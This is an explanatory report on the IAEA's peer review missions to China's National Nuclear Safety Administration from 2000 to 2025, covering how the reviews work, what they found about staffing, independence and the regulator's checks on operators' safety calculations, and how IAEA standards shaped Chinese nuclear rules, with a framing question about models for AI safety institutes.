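# IAEA peer reviews of China's nuclear safety regulator, and whether they offer a model for AI safety institutes

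## How an IAEA peer review works and who regulates nuclear safety in China

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, founded in 1957. It promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy, checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and publishes safety standards for reactors, radioactive sources and waste. When a government asks, the IAEA also organises a peer review mission, in which a team of foreign experts compares the country's practice with the standards and gives advice. China had 59 power reactors in operation and 32 under construction in July 2025 (IAEA, 2025). Since 2000, it has repeatedly invited missions to its nuclear regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA).

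Several governments have recently founded AI safety institutes, public bodies that test the most capable AI models and study their risks but usually have no power to license or ban them. These institutes also need a way to show foreign counterparts that their work is sound. Whether they could adopt IAEA-style peer review depends on what a review mission involves and what kind of body it reviews.

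### Standards the IAEA can write but not enforce

Article III of the IAEA's Statute authorises the organisation to set safety standards and to provide for their application to its own operations and to projects that rely on its help. The standards can be applied to the rest of a country's nuclear programme only if the country asks. Outside the projects it helps, the IAEA cannot enter a reactor to check its safety, fine the operator or order a shutdown.

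The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018) set out three tiers of standards. Safety Fundamentals state principles, Safety Requirements state what "shall" be done, and Safety Guides use "should" to recommend ways of meeting the requirements. The requirements are not generally legally binding on a state until it writes them into domestic law. China has three layers of binding law: laws of the National People's Congress, regulations of the State Council (the cabinet) and rules of the ministries. Chinese safety guides and technical documents rank lower and serve as guidance, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to People's Republic of China* (2010).

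The Convention on Nuclear Safety adds some pressure by having its parties write national reports and question one another's. It had 96 parties at the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025). The European Union's nuclear safety directive goes further and requires member states to complete a peer review every ten years, according to the nuclear news agency NucNet. China has no such obligation and invited the IAEA to conduct its reviews.

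The IAEA's safeguards work, which is the side of the agency that readers of news about Iran mostly know, is separate from its safety peer reviews. Under a safeguards agreement, which binds the state that signs it, IAEA inspectors verify that nuclear material is not used for weapons. Disputes can come before the Board of Governors, where member states oversee the agency's work. Iran's agreement was on the Board's agenda in November 2025, and *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Li Song under the agenda item 6(f)* (Li, 2025) gave China's view of the case. Safety recommendations normally go only to the government that asked for them, but the Board does see combined results from many missions. In its 2025 review, the IAEA listed weak independence of regulators among the problems that missions keep finding.

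The IAEA uses different terms for safeguards inspections and peer reviews. Its accounts for 2021 describe safeguards travel as being for "inspection work", whereas its announcement of the 2010 peer review mission to China called the mission "not an inspection, nor an audit" (IAEA, 2010). Safety inspection is the job of the national regulator, whose staff check an operator against its licence and can follow up with penalties, while visiting peer reviewers can do neither.

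### Who asks, who prepares and who chooses the team

An Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission examines a country's safety regulator together with the laws and ministries around it. The IAEA developed the service because its older reviews and appraisals overlapped. China's 2000 mission and its 2004 follow-up took place under an earlier service. In its guidelines for that service, the IAEA (2002) already described its advice as leaving ultimate responsibility with the state. The 2018 IRRS guidelines replaced a 2013 version, so China's 2010 mission followed older rules, though the main steps were the same.

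A government formally requests a review two to three years ahead. The IAEA may suggest that a state consider one, but can do no more than that. The body that hosts the review need not be the ministry that requested it. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes first full-scope IRRS mission to the UK* (2019), Britain's business ministry requested the 2019 review, the Office for Nuclear Regulation hosted it, and it covered fifteen regulatory bodies.

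Under the IAEA's guidelines, a full mission covers ten core modules, including the duties of government, licensing, inspection, enforcement and emergency preparedness, as well as discussions of policy issues chosen mostly by the host. A government that wants to leave out an agency or a type of facility must formally notify the IAEA, and it then gets a "limited scope" mission unless the omission is minor. The 2010 mission to China left out transport, medical exposure and nuclear security. The IAEA described the 2025 mission as full-scope.

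The host regulator does most of the early work. It answers sets of questions in SARIS, an IAEA software tool, about whether rules exist and whether they are applied. It then analyses its own answers and drafts an action plan for the gaps. The IAEA expects this to take nine months or longer, and it describes the mission as a "peer verification of the host's self-assessment findings". The review therefore depends heavily on the host's candour, because the reviewers have about two weeks to find any weakness the regulator has overlooked or prefers not to mention.

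Six to nine months before the visit, the team leader and an IAEA coordinator meet the host for about two days to agree on terms of reference. At least two months before the visit, the host delivers the "advance reference material": the self-assessment, the action plan, a summary, and the relevant laws and procedures, with the main laws in English. As a last resort, the IAEA can postpone the mission if the material is too thin to review. China's timetable in 2010 was tighter than the one in the later guidelines. The preparatory meeting took place on 22 and 23 April, the documents followed in May, and the team arrived in July.

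The IAEA chooses the reviewers in consultation with the host. National regulators nominate available experts, and the coordinator and team leader recruit from among them, taking conflicts of interest into account. A team typically has 12 to 21 experts, ideally half of them with experience of such missions. The host is consulted on the choice of leader and the expertise it wants, but nobody from the host country may join the team. Mike Weightman, then Britain's chief nuclear inspector, led the 2010 mission to China. His team had 17 regulators (including him) from 15 countries, four IAEA staff and an assistant. Mark Foy, also a former British chief inspector, led the 2025 mission, whose 20 outside experts came from 17 countries, including the United States, Russia and Pakistan.

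The reviewers are therefore literally peers. They do the same job in other countries, and their own regulators may well host a mission later. They also go to learn, and the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS)* page mentions the insights that team members take back to their countries. All this gives them a close knowledge of the work and possibly a reason to be courteous.

The guidelines are less definite about funding. The coordinator confirms the source of funding before the mission, and an assistant prepares a cost estimate and accepts "extra-budgetary" funds (money from outside the IAEA's regular budget). Afterwards, the IAEA sends an invoice or returns the balance. The host supplies offices, interpreters and local transport. For a sister service that reviews plans for research reactors, the IAEA lists its technical cooperation programme, extra-budgetary contributions and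 cost sharing by the host government as funding sources. IRRS funding looks similar, with the split settled case by case.

### Two weeks in the country

A mission lasts 9 to 15 days. The team leader opens by telling the host's senior officials that the visit is neither an inspection nor an audit. The reviewers then read further documents, interview people and watch the regulator's staff at work.

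The IAEA wants the interviews to be an exchange of views rather than an interrogation. Besides the regulator, reviewers also interview ministries, technical institutes and companies. When they talk to licence holders, the IAEA prefers the regulator to stay out of the room so that people can speak freely.

At a nuclear site, the reviewers watch the national inspectors at work rather than assessing the site themselves. They do this no later than the fourth day of the review, so that they can include their observations in the report. In 2010 the team's visits in China included the Qinshan nuclear power plant, a fuel company, an equipment manufacturer, Tsinghua University, a Beijing hospital and a waste disposal facility in Guangdong. This method is limited because the site knows well in advance that the reviewers are coming, and the guidelines call for only one visit per broad category of facility,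 a small sample in a country with as many plants as China.

Every evening the team meets to compare notes and work towards agreed findings. The host's liaison officer attends.

### How an observation becomes a recommendation

Reviewers record each finding in a table that lists what they observed, the relevant IAEA standard, and their conclusion. If the host does not fully meet a Safety Requirement, they must write a recommendation ("the government should ..."). They write a suggestion ("should consider ...") where they see a possible improvement, and record a good practice where the host does something that other regulators could copy.

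The IAEA's main text on governments and regulators is General Safety Requirements Part 1, whose revised edition contains 36 numbered requirements. Under Requirement 3, a government must establish a regulatory body through its legal system and give it the authority, competence and resources it needs. In the 2010 report on China, the reviewers observed that an official document had set up the regulator "as a name rather than a real body" within the environment ministry, and that the government fixed its administrative structures for five years at a time, which held back the growth the regulator needed to keep up with China's reactor programme. They therefore recommended (R3) that the government strengthen the NNSA as "a real integrated regulatory Authority" inside the ministry, under a vice minister mainly occupied with safety regulation. Two more recommendations, one on budget and staff and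 one on freedom in hiring, cite the same requirement.

The finding cites Requirement 3, which is part of a text that the IAEA's member states have approved, so the host cannot easily dismiss the problem as foreign reviewers' preference. But Requirement 3 doesn't mention vice ministers or integration. The reviewers based that remedy on their own judgement of what would work in that particular government, so a host could accept the finding and still dispute the remedy.

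Near the front of its report on China, the IAEA warns that the number of recommendations does not measure the state of a regulator and that readers should not compare totals between countries.

### Comments, publication and follow-up

The host receives the draft in the second week and may correct facts, but by then the recommendations are in their final form and the team has the final say. The host has a better chance to influence them earlier, because the IAEA encourages reviewers to show provisional recommendations to their counterparts for feedback as soon as the team has agreed on them. The team leader must also make sure that recommendations to the government are realistically achievable. This is not improper in an advisory service, since a recommendation that nobody can carry out is not much use. But a reader of the published report would not be able to tell whether the team had softened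 the wording at that stage.

The IAEA issues a press release after the closing meeting. The final report should follow within two months of receiving the host's comments. The host controls any wider distribution for the next 90 days, after which the IAEA publishes the report unless the host asks to keep it restricted. The coordinator can also move parts of the text into a confidential annex. Britain required ministerial agreement to release its 2019 report. At the end of the China mission, the IAEA announced that the Chinese government planned to make the 2025 report public.

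Under the guidelines, the decision to carry out an action plan rests "entirely" with the host country's authorities. The main check is a follow-up mission, which should come two to four years later and which the host also has to request. Where possible, the IAEA sends some of the same people. The reviewers mark each earlier recommendation or suggestion as open, closed, or closed "on the basis of progress made and confidence in effective completion". The last category lets them close an item before the host has finished the work. They judge each item against the standards in force at the time of the original mission, even if the IAEA has since tightened them.

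The IAEA considers a ten-year cycle of full missions ideal. China's follow-up to the 2010 mission took place in 2016, after six years rather than four, and its next full mission took place in 2025.

Two other IAEA services use similar methods on different subjects. An Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) reviews how an operator runs a nuclear power plant. The IAEA has sent out 227 of these teams in more than forty years, as well as 167 follow-ups. At the San'ao plant in June 2025, the IAEA (2025) gave the draft report to the plant's managers for factual comments before the final version went to the Chinese government. The International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) covers protection against theft and sabotage, so its reports are far more sensitive.

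| | IRRS | OSART | IPPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the review | The safety regulator, with the laws and ministries around it | The operator of one nuclear power plant | The state's protection of nuclear material and facilities |
| Benchmark | IAEA safety standards, chiefly General Safety Requirements Part 1 | IAEA safety standards for plant operation | The physical protection convention and IAEA security guidance |
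| Host | The regulator, at the government's request | The plant, at the government's request | The responsible state authority |
| What the public sees | Press release, then the full report unless the government objects | Press release; the government can keep the full report restricted | Usually a press release; the report is normally confidential |

### The NNSA and its neighbours

The Chinese government founded the NNSA in 1984, before the country had an operating power reactor. Reorganisations in 1998, 2003 and 2008 left it under the environment ministry, called the Ministry of Ecology and Environment since 2018. The NNSA is in effect a part of that ministry with its own title. A vice minister serves as its administrator. Li Ganjie held both posts in 2010, as did Dong Baotong in 2025.

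According to the IAEA's 2010 report, a Department of Nuclear and Radiation Safety with twelve technical divisions was then responsible for power plants, research reactors, fuel facilities, safety equipment and radioactive sources. Six regional offices, in Shanghai, Shenzhen, Chengdu, Beijing, Lanzhou and Dalian, worked under the headquarters. The environmental bureaus of the 31 provinces oversaw all but the most dangerous category of radioactive sources, and the health ministry had separate responsibilities for medical uses and workers' exposure.

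The NNSA relies on the technical expertise of the Nuclear and Radiation Safety Center, an in-house support organisation whose engineers help it check the safety analyses that operators submit. In 2010 the NNSA also had an advisory committee of 100 experts from universities, technical institutes and industry. The industry members gave the regulator the views of companies it regulated while it was developing its rules.

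Other bodies plan and promote nuclear power. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning body, drew up the nuclear expansion plan for 2005 to 2020, which the State Council approved. The National Energy Administration handles energy policy. In 2010 it was also preparing a five-year nuclear safety plan with input from the NNSA, so promotion and regulation were not fully separate. The IAEA describes the China Atomic Energy Authority as overseeing the nuclear industry. At the time of the 2010 mission, the authority was planning a deep repository for high-level waste jointly with the environment ministry. The largest plant operators, China National Nuclear Corporation and China General Nuclear Power Group (the owner of San'ao), are state-owned. Reviewers interviewed both companies in 2010.

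The NNSA answers to a different ministry from the bodies that promote nuclear power, so the 2010 team found no problem with its place in the government. But they all ultimately report to the State Council, which approves the expansion plans. The IAEA's criteria for independence also require adequate resources, competent staff and freedom from political interference in the regulator's decisions. Reviewers can check reporting lines on an organisation chart, but it is much harder to learn from two weeks of interviews whether a vice minister could hold up a state company's reactor after the State Council had approved it.

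## What the reviews of China's regulator found, 2000 to 2025

The IAEA has reviewed the NNSA five times. The 2000 and 2004 reviews were done under an older service, and those in 2010, 2016 and 2025 under the IRRS. In the last three reviews, the visiting regulators judged the Chinese system sound overall. Each time they also worried that China was adding reactors faster than its regulator could grow to supervise them.

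The 2010 team reviewed the recommendations of 2000 and 2004, and at least one issue from those earlier reviews was still open. According to the IAEA's 2010 report, the 2004 team had already noted China's plan for a law that would combine the regulator's scattered legal powers. China still had no such law in 2010 or 2016.

### The 2010 mission

When the team arrived in July 2010, China had 11 power reactors in operation and 28 under construction, and it was aiming for around 100 by 2020. The reviewers found a comprehensive regulatory framework that drew heavily on IAEA standards. They also found it fragmented, with powers and duties spread across many documents of different legal rank, and somewhat out of date for a country planning so many new reactors. The main regulation on civil nuclear installations dated from 1986.

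The reviewers praised several Chinese practices. The NNSA examined and registered nuclear safety engineers (about 1,000 of them by the end of 2009), licensed the companies that made safety equipment, and brought the utilities together regularly to exchange safety information. Its inspectors had unrestricted access to the plants.

Many of the 39 recommendations and 40 suggestions were specific. The NNSA had registered many foreign factories as suppliers to Chinese plants but seldom inspected them, relying instead on reports from the plant operators buying the equipment. A disposal site for low- and intermediate-level waste in Guangdong was operating under a temporary permit that did not allow the operator to backfill or cap the disposal units, and the reviewers told the NNSA that this could not continue. One NNSA division had two permanent staff members and one temporary one. It supervised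 18 research reactors and critical assemblies (experimental set-ups that sustain a chain reaction at very low power) and also handled special projects such as licensing a high-temperature reactor.

The reviewers learned of some of the more important weaknesses from the Chinese side. In its self-assessment, the NNSA wrote that it urgently needed more technical competence, and that operators of research reactors were not required to have independent experts verify their safety analyses. The reviewers confirmed the second point in interviews. When they recommended strengthening the NNSA within the environment ministry (R3), they understood that the ministry already agreed but had not yet taken the change to the State Council.

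So the mission gave the regulator an international argument for what it already wanted from the rest of the government. That may well be one of the most useful things a peer review can do, since a ministry asking for a bigger and stronger department is easier to suspect of self-interest than seventeen foreign regulators are. But because the regulator already wanted these changes, the mission's effect is hard to measure. The government had approved large increases in the NNSA's staff before the team arrived, and it might have carried out other reforms without any foreign advice. The Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, eight months after the mission, gave it another reason to reform.

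### What it meant to close a finding in 2016

Ramzi Jammal of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission led the follow-up mission in August and September 2016. His team had eleven regulators from ten countries, five of whom had taken part in 2010. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Report to China* (2016), they reviewed all the earlier findings and two new subjects, environmental monitoring and China's response to Fukushima. They thought the Chinese authorities had acted promptly and effectively after the accident, and called the NNSA "an effective and credible regulatory body".

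| | Total | Closed | Closed on progress and confidence | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 39 | 30 | 3 | 6 |
| Suggestions | 40 | 32 | 6 | 2 |
| Both | 79 | 62 | 9 | 8 |

By a strict count, the team closed 77% of the recommendations and 80% of the suggestions, or 78% of all 79 findings. Including the middle category raises the rates to 85% for recommendations, 95% for suggestions and 90% overall.

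The follow-up team closed some items before China had finished the work, so the closures don't show that China had done 90% of what the reviewers had asked. In 2010 the team recommended that China pass the nuclear safety law (R2), recommended that it make operators primarily responsible for safety (R6), and suggested a further clause to the same effect. China had not passed the law by 2016. The follow-up team left R2 open but closed the other two on the basis of progress and confidence, because the draft law contained the article they called for. The team also closed a suggestion about matching the control of fuel facilities to their hazards, although the NNSA did not expect the guidance for it to be ready until 2020 or later.

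Even a full closure did not always mean that China had taken the advice. The 2010 team had suggested that the NNSA consider a procedure for supervising the training of workers at fuel facilities. The NNSA still had no such procedure in 2016, but the reviewers closed the suggestion because the regional offices were checking the training in practice. The 2010 team had also wanted a single agency for the disposal of radioactive waste. China decided against it, and the reviewers accepted this because the IAEA requirement behind the suggestion only makes the operator of a disposal site responsible for its safety, and Chinese rules already did that.

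Each of these decisions is reasonable on its own, since the reviewers' job is to compare a country with the standards, not with their predecessors' preferences. But the decisions also show why the 2016 report repeats the IAEA's warning against comparing totals between countries. Two teams could review the same regulator, divide their advice into items differently, and arrive at quite different closure rates.

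The team was less accommodating about radiation protection for workers. In 2010 the reviewers had found that the NNSA and the health ministry both supervised it, with separate dose records and possibly different investigation levels, and had recommended that the authorities coordinate (R7). In Beijing in 2016, the NNSA pointed to meetings with the health authorities and a new notice that divided up the monitoring of medical uses. Some of the reviewers then visited a company's irradiation facility and learned that a third body, the State Administration of Work Safety, had recently taken over some of the health ministry's duties. Those duties overlapped with the NNSA's, and the two regulators did not coordinate their supervision. This undercut the NNSA's account, so the team left open both R7 and a related suggestion.

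(The 2010 report has an odd sentence on this overlap. After a paragraph on the gaps and conflicts that it could cause, the text adds that duplicate responsibility "is better for radiation protection". That reads like a comment from the Chinese side that found its way into the final version, though there is no way to tell from the report itself.)

R8, on a national strategy for radioactive waste and spent fuel, also remained open. China had firm plans for the next five years and, for some kinds of waste, the next few decades, but the reviewers wanted an inventory of present and future waste and a policy for the very long term. They asked, for instance, who would monitor a repository after it closed, or if its operator ceased to exist. R2 was still open because of the missing law. R16, on independent checks on research reactors, was open too. The team also found that the NNSA still did not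 require users of radioactive sources to set money aside for dealing with the sources at the end of their lives. Provincial governments paid in practice, with help from the central government in special cases such as bankruptcy, but no legal provision required them to.

The 2016 team added three new recommendations. The most pressing concerned licence extensions for old reactors. The NNSA had a policy on extensions but no formal process or guidelines for reviewing an application, and the licence of the first reactor at Qinshan was due to expire in 2021, after 30 years. The other two recommendations concerned money for decommissioning smaller facilities and plans for reducing waste.

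China also asked the mission for advice on exports. The NNSA had agreements with regulators in 18 countries, many of which intended to buy Chinese reactors. The reviewers told it to inform these regulators quickly and frankly about any safety problem in the design, manufacture or operation of Chinese technology. This is demanding advice for a regulator whose government is also trying to sell the reactors.

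### Independence in law

The 2010 team had no objection to the NNSA's place in the government, and the 2016 report lists no earlier findings under independence. But several findings under other headings concern the regulator's independence.

The 2010 reviewers thought that China's licensing process supported the regulator's independence. The Nuclear and Radiation Safety Center first reviewed an application, headquarters staff drafted the licence, and for important decisions the advisory committee gave an opinion before the vice minister signed. The reviewers described the committee's members as independent experts, although some came from the utilities. Members had to stay out of discussions about their own facilities, and Chinese officials stressed to the reviewers that industry members served as experts, not as representatives of their companies. How well this works depends on how freely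 an engineer at one state company can criticise a project of another, or of his own employer's partner, which the reviewers did not discuss.

The reviewers also commented on China's 2003 law on radioactive pollution, whose stated purposes include promoting nuclear energy. They remarked that countries more commonly keep promotion out of laws that protect health and the environment.

In 2010 the China Atomic Energy Authority, which sat on the industry's side of the government, was also the national channel to the IAEA and chaired the committee that decided which Chinese incidents to report to the IAEA's international database. The review team recommended that the NNSA become the national coordinator for these reports (R10) and suggested that it have its own line of communication with the IAEA. By 2016 the NNSA had asked to become the coordinator and could upload incident reports itself in the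 meantime. It also had its own staff at the Chinese mission in Vienna, where the Atomic Energy Authority was still the lead organisation. The IAEA team called that arrangement "not optimal" but closed both the recommendation and the suggestion, as it saw no evidence of interference.

The most important piece was the Nuclear Safety Act, which Chinese officials planned in 2010 to pass within three years. The NNSA sent a first draft to the National People's Congress in 2013, and a committee of the congress then wrote a new draft from it. The 2016 reviewers wanted the act to state unequivocally that the regulator was independent, and to separate it from any body whose interests could unduly influence its decisions. The China Atomic Energy Authority was also drafting a second law, the Atomic Energy Act, on the development and promotion of the industry, and the reviewers warned the government not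 to let it restrict the NNSA's powers.

The reviewers never saw the latest draft of the safety act. Chinese officials showed them the 2013 version, explained that the latest draft was not yet public, and assured them that it still contained the three principles the reviewers cared about: an independent regulator, transparency, and the operator's responsibility for safety. The team had to rely on this assurance for the most important legal question of the mission. That seems to have been the best anyone could do at the time, and the team was right to keep R2 open. The congress passed the law in 2017, thirteen years after the 2004 mission noted the plan for it.

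In 2025 Mark Foy, who led that year's review team, said that China had made impressive headway over the past decade in establishing "a capable and independent regulatory body". The IAEA's announcement does not describe the evidence for this. The evidence from earlier missions was mostly about structure, such as who reported to whom, which laws gave the regulator its powers and how it handled applications. The 2010 report gives one hint of how the NNSA used its powers. Operators could appeal against its decisions, and some users of radiation sources had done so, but no operator of a nuclear installation had ever asked for a review. Perhaps the NNSA settled disagreements with the companies before making decisions, or perhaps it rarely made decisions they strongly objected to.

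### Staff and money against a growing fleet

The 2010 team's discussions with staff and managers at the NNSA and the Center indicated that the regulator had too few people to do its job effectively, although the team thought there were enough qualified staff to control radiation sources. The NNSA was expecting about eight applications a year for new reactors. The government had promised to raise the technical staff to 1,000 within a few years and to 2,000 by 2020. The reviewers doubted that the NNSA could find so many people quickly, especially experienced ones, because the industry paid better and was hiring from the same pool. The NNSA's answer was to recruit graduates and train them. Some experts at the Center told the reviewers that even the planned increase would not be enough.

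Six years later, the government had apparently delivered. But the two reports disagree about where the regulator started.

| | 2010, from the 2010 report | 2010, from the 2016 report | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters staff | 59 | 59 | 85 | not given |
| Regional offices | about 200 | 100 | 331 | not given |
| Nuclear and Radiation Safety Center | about 230 | 162 | 600 | not given |
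| Total | about 490 | 321 | 1,016 | not given |
| Reactors in operation | 11 | 10 | 32 | 59 |
| Reactors under construction | 28 | not given | 24 | 32 |

The staff tripled according to the later report's figures, as did the number of operating reactors, but only doubled according to the earlier report's. The Center was hiring quickly in 2010, so the later report's lower baseline may come from an earlier date, but 170 people is a large difference for a regulator of that size.

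The 2016 figures for the regional offices (331 people) and the Center (600) may count authorised posts rather than employees. They are exactly the numbers the government had approved before the 2010 mission, and an organisation with normal turnover rarely has exactly as many people as posts. The IAEA's text presents them as staff, and the reviewers closed the recommendation on resources (R4) because the NNSA "has adequate resources available".

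Even so, the regulator had clearly grown considerably. The NNSA had about 13 people per reactor in 2010 (or 8, using the lower baseline) and 18 in 2016, counting both operating reactors and those under construction, which also need licensing reviews and inspections. The ratio is crude because the same people also oversaw research reactors, nearly 100 fuel-cycle facilities and 120,000 radiation sources (IAEA 2016).

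The budget for nuclear and radiation safety regulation rose from 11 million yuan in 2010 to 45 million in 2016. This is presumably one budget line among several, because 45 million yuan divided among a thousand people is about 45,000 each, which could hardly pay their salaries. In 2013 the government separately approved 749 million yuan for a research centre where the NNSA could develop and test its own technical methods, and construction began at the end of 2015.

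Chinese officials told the 2016 team that civil servants' salaries had been rising while those at state-owned companies such as the nuclear plants had been falling, and that a vacancy at the NNSA could attract hundreds of applicants. The team then closed the recommendation to give the NNSA more flexibility in hiring (R5), although the regulator was still bound to the government's unified wage system. The 2010 team's main concern was whether the NNSA could hire and keep senior engineers, which the number of applicants does not establish, although it does suggest that the job had become attractive.

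The fleet's slower growth also helped, because it gave the regulator time that the 2010 reviewers had not expected it to have. At the time of the 2010 mission, China planned to have around 100 reactors by 2020. By 2016 the target was down to about 90 in operation or under construction, and China reached it some five years late, with 91 in July 2025.

But the shortage came up again in 2025, when staffing was one of two policy issues that the mission discussed with the NNSA. Foy said that the regulator would have to recruit and train a significant number of additional people in the coming years. At the 2016 ratio, 91 reactors would require about 1,650 staff. The IAEA has also put the number of operating units in mid-2025 at 57 instead of 59, which might reflect an older cut-off date and changes the estimate by fewer than 40 people. The NNSA was well above this level if the government kept its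 promise of 2,000 staff by 2020, but if staffing stayed near 1,000, it had fewer people per reactor than in 2010. The announcement doesn't include staff numbers, but a regulator with twice as many people as in 2016 would probably not have chosen to discuss a staff shortage unless the planned expansion is very large. China was planning 21 more units beyond those 91.

Closing a finding like R4 does not resolve it permanently, because hiring regulators, unlike passing a law, has to continue for as long as a country keeps building reactors.

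### Who repeats the operator's calculations

The 2010 review team wanted the NNSA to repeat more of the operators' safety calculations itself. Before a reactor is built or started, its operator has to show by calculation that the plant could survive accidents such as a broken cooling pipe. The regulator can read these calculations and ask questions about them. It can also repeat them with its own staff and computer codes, which takes much longer but may reveal errors that a reader would miss.

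The Center tried to run its own accident analyses for every power reactor design in China. It had codes for the older designs and the Russian ones. For two new foreign designs, the American AP1000 and the French EPR, it had done no analyses before the NNSA licensed their construction, and planned to do them only at the operating stage. It was to get the AP1000 codes from the US regulator and had not made a final choice of codes for the EPR. The reviewers suggested that the NNSA do this work before the construction licence where possible. The analyses are most useful then, because a design error costs far more to correct in a half-built plant. The Center had no suitable tools for high-temperature gas reactors, fast reactors or research reactors.

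The reviewers found a similar gap in the analysis of accident probabilities. The Chinese design code required a "Level 3" study, which follows an accident from its causes to its effects on the public and includes external causes such as earthquakes. In practice, the NNSA followed its own evaluation principles and asked only for a Level 1 study, which stops at damage to the reactor core, and only for causes inside the plant. The team recommended that the NNSA make sure its rules, guides and evaluation principles did not conflict (R21).

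The problem at fuel facilities was independence. Assessing the safety of a fuel facility requires criticality calculations, which check that nuclear material cannot start a chain reaction by accident. The Center lacked the staff to do them, so it passed them to the China Institute of Atomic Energy, the main research arm of China National Nuclear Corporation. The corporation operates several of the fuel facilities, so the regulator was relying on part of the company to check the company's own work. The IAEA reviewers noted that this could cast doubt on the independence of the checks, and recommended that the NNSA do the calculations itself or find someone with no ties to the operators (R23). They learned of the arrangement by talking to staff about who did the calculations, which an organisation chart would not have shown.

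Research reactor operators did not have to get their analyses independently verified. The 2010 team considered this a shortcoming that mattered for safety and wrote that there was no evidence of such verification in practice. Yet its recommendation ends with the words "reflecting existing practices", which suggests that operators were already doing it. The reviewers may have meant something else by this phrase, or somebody may have added it to make the recommendation easier to accept.

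By 2016 the Center had become more capable and relied less on outside organisations. The NNSA had begun to require outside experts to declare they had no conflict of interest, and the National Audit Office checked its compliance with the procedure. But the recommendation on research reactors was still open. The NNSA wanted to wait for a new IAEA standard on these reactors before revising its own code, and had scheduled the revision for between 2016 and 2020.

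The 2010 team had noticed that China sometimes put off its own rules because the IAEA was about to revise the relevant standard, and had advised it not to wait. In this case, waiting was a strange side effect of taking international standards seriously, and it left a recognised safety gap open for at least six years.

### The 2025 mission

After the follow-up, Jammal's team advised China to host its next full review within ten years of the 2010 mission, because the nuclear programme was changing fast. China hosted it after fifteen years, in a 12-day mission that ended on 11 July 2025. The review covered subjects that the 2010 team had left out, including transport, medical exposure and the overlap between safety and security. The reviewers watched Chinese regulators at work at seven kinds of site, including a power plant, a research reactor and a hospital. They also met the China Atomic Energy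 Authority, the energy administration and the health commission.

The IAEA mentions two good practices in its announcement. The first is the NNSA's use of AI-based tools in decision-making, safety oversight and knowledge management, in which the team saw "unique advances". The mission also discussed the effect of AI on regulation as its second policy issue. The IAEA does not describe what the NNSA's tools do, so it is unclear whether they help staff find documents, for example, or help judge an operator's safety case. This matters because a tool that helps judge safety cases would itself need independent checking.

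According to the full review report, NNSA staff shared experience through QQ and WeChat, two of the most popular messaging apps in China, on which inspectors had set up discussion groups with more than 1,000 members. The IAEA's 2016 announcement had described the apps as "specially developed computer software".

The other good practice is a series of regular high-level meetings between the NNSA and senior figures from the whole industry. The team liked these because they gave everyone a common understanding of safety priorities. They probably do, and because a few large state-owned operators run the fleet, the meetings are an efficient way to spread a lesson from one plant to all the others. They would also give the industry a natural opportunity to influence its regulator. The 2010 team was alert to the same risk with resident inspectors, and suggested that the NNSA move them between sites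 before they became too close to the plants.

The announcement lists four areas for improvement, without distinguishing recommendations from suggestions:

- clearer strategies for protecting people in a nuclear or radiological emergency
- a documented process for drawing up inspection plans for nuclear facilities
- a comprehensive programme for overseeing safety culture, meaning the attitudes and habits that determine how seriously an organisation takes safety
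- better processes for keeping Chinese rules, guides and standards in line with the latest IAEA standards

At least two of these had come up before. In 2010 the reviewers found that the NNSA did no specific assessments of safety culture, and suggested that it make sure it had people who could do them. Fifteen years later, the NNSA still lacked a comprehensive programme, although Foy thought that China had been promoting a healthy safety culture. The item on keeping rules up to date is similar to the delay over research reactors, and it is likely to recur as long as the IAEA revises its standards and China bases its rules on them.

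None of the four is about the NNSA's basic powers or its place in the government, which took up much of the 2010 report. This is consistent with the regulator having matured, so that reviewers can now concentrate on how it does its work. But the IAEA presented the list as a selection, and press releases at the end of a mission tend to be politely worded. Its 2016 announcement covered the main conclusions fairly, including the missing law and the lack of a waste strategy that matched the expansion. It left out two problems that the team had kept open, the lack of coordination over workers' radiation protection and the unverified analyses at research reactors.

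All the 2025 findings given here come from the IAEA's announcement. The full report, which the IAEA expected to deliver to the Chinese government around October 2025, about three months after the mission, would be much more useful. The government planned to publish it, whereas in 2016 Chinese authorities told the IAEA that they would release only the executive summary. The full 2016 report is nevertheless on the IAEA's website, and most of what outsiders can learn about the follow-up comes from the pages after the summary, including which findings the team closed on the basis of a draft or a promise.

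## How IAEA standards became Chinese rules

China was borrowing from the IAEA's safety standards long before it asked foreign regulators to review its rules. Comparing the texts shows how closely the NNSA followed the standards. It is harder to establish why, and the reviews are only one of several possible explanations.

### Which rules bind

The NNSA numbers its documents in two series. HAF, short for the Chinese words for nuclear safety law, covers binding rules, and HAD covers guides. The HAF series includes rules of different legal rank. HAF 001 is a State Council regulation, whereas the NNSA itself issued HAF 102 on reactor design and HAF 103 on operation.

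| Layer | Who issues it | Example | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Nuclear Safety Law (2017) | Yes |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | HAF 001 (1986), on civil nuclear installations | Yes |
| Department rule | NNSA or a ministry | HAF 102, on design | Yes |
| Mandatory national standard | National standards authority | GB 18871 (2002), on radiation protection | Yes |
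| Guide | NNSA | HAD guide on earthquake-resistant design | No, but the operator must justify another method |
| Recommended industry standard | Energy authorities | NB/T 20031 (2010), on hydrogen after an accident | Not by itself |

China's split between HAF rules and HAD guides resembles the IAEA's split between requirements and guides. The 1991 edition of the design rule, the National Nuclear Safety Administration's *核电厂设计安全规定*, sets out what a design must achieve, leaves the method open and refers designers to a list of guides. Designers may depart from a guide. Under the regulator's *Seismic Design and Verification of Nuclear Power Plants* (1996), for example, they can use other methods if they prove to the regulator that these create no undue risk. Proving this takes time, so following the guide is probably the easiest route to a licence, even though it isn't binding.

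### Three editions of the design rule

The NNSA has revised its design and operating rules in the wake of new IAEA standards, sometimes within months and sometimes after many years.

| Chinese rule | IAEA model | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|
| HAF 102 (1991), design | 50-C-D, revised 1988 | 3 |
| HAF 102 (2004) | NS-R-1 (2000) | 4 |
| HAF 102 (2016) | SSR-2/1 (2012, revised 2016) | 4, or under 1 from the revision |
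| HAF 103 (2004), operation | NS-R-2 (2000) | 4 |
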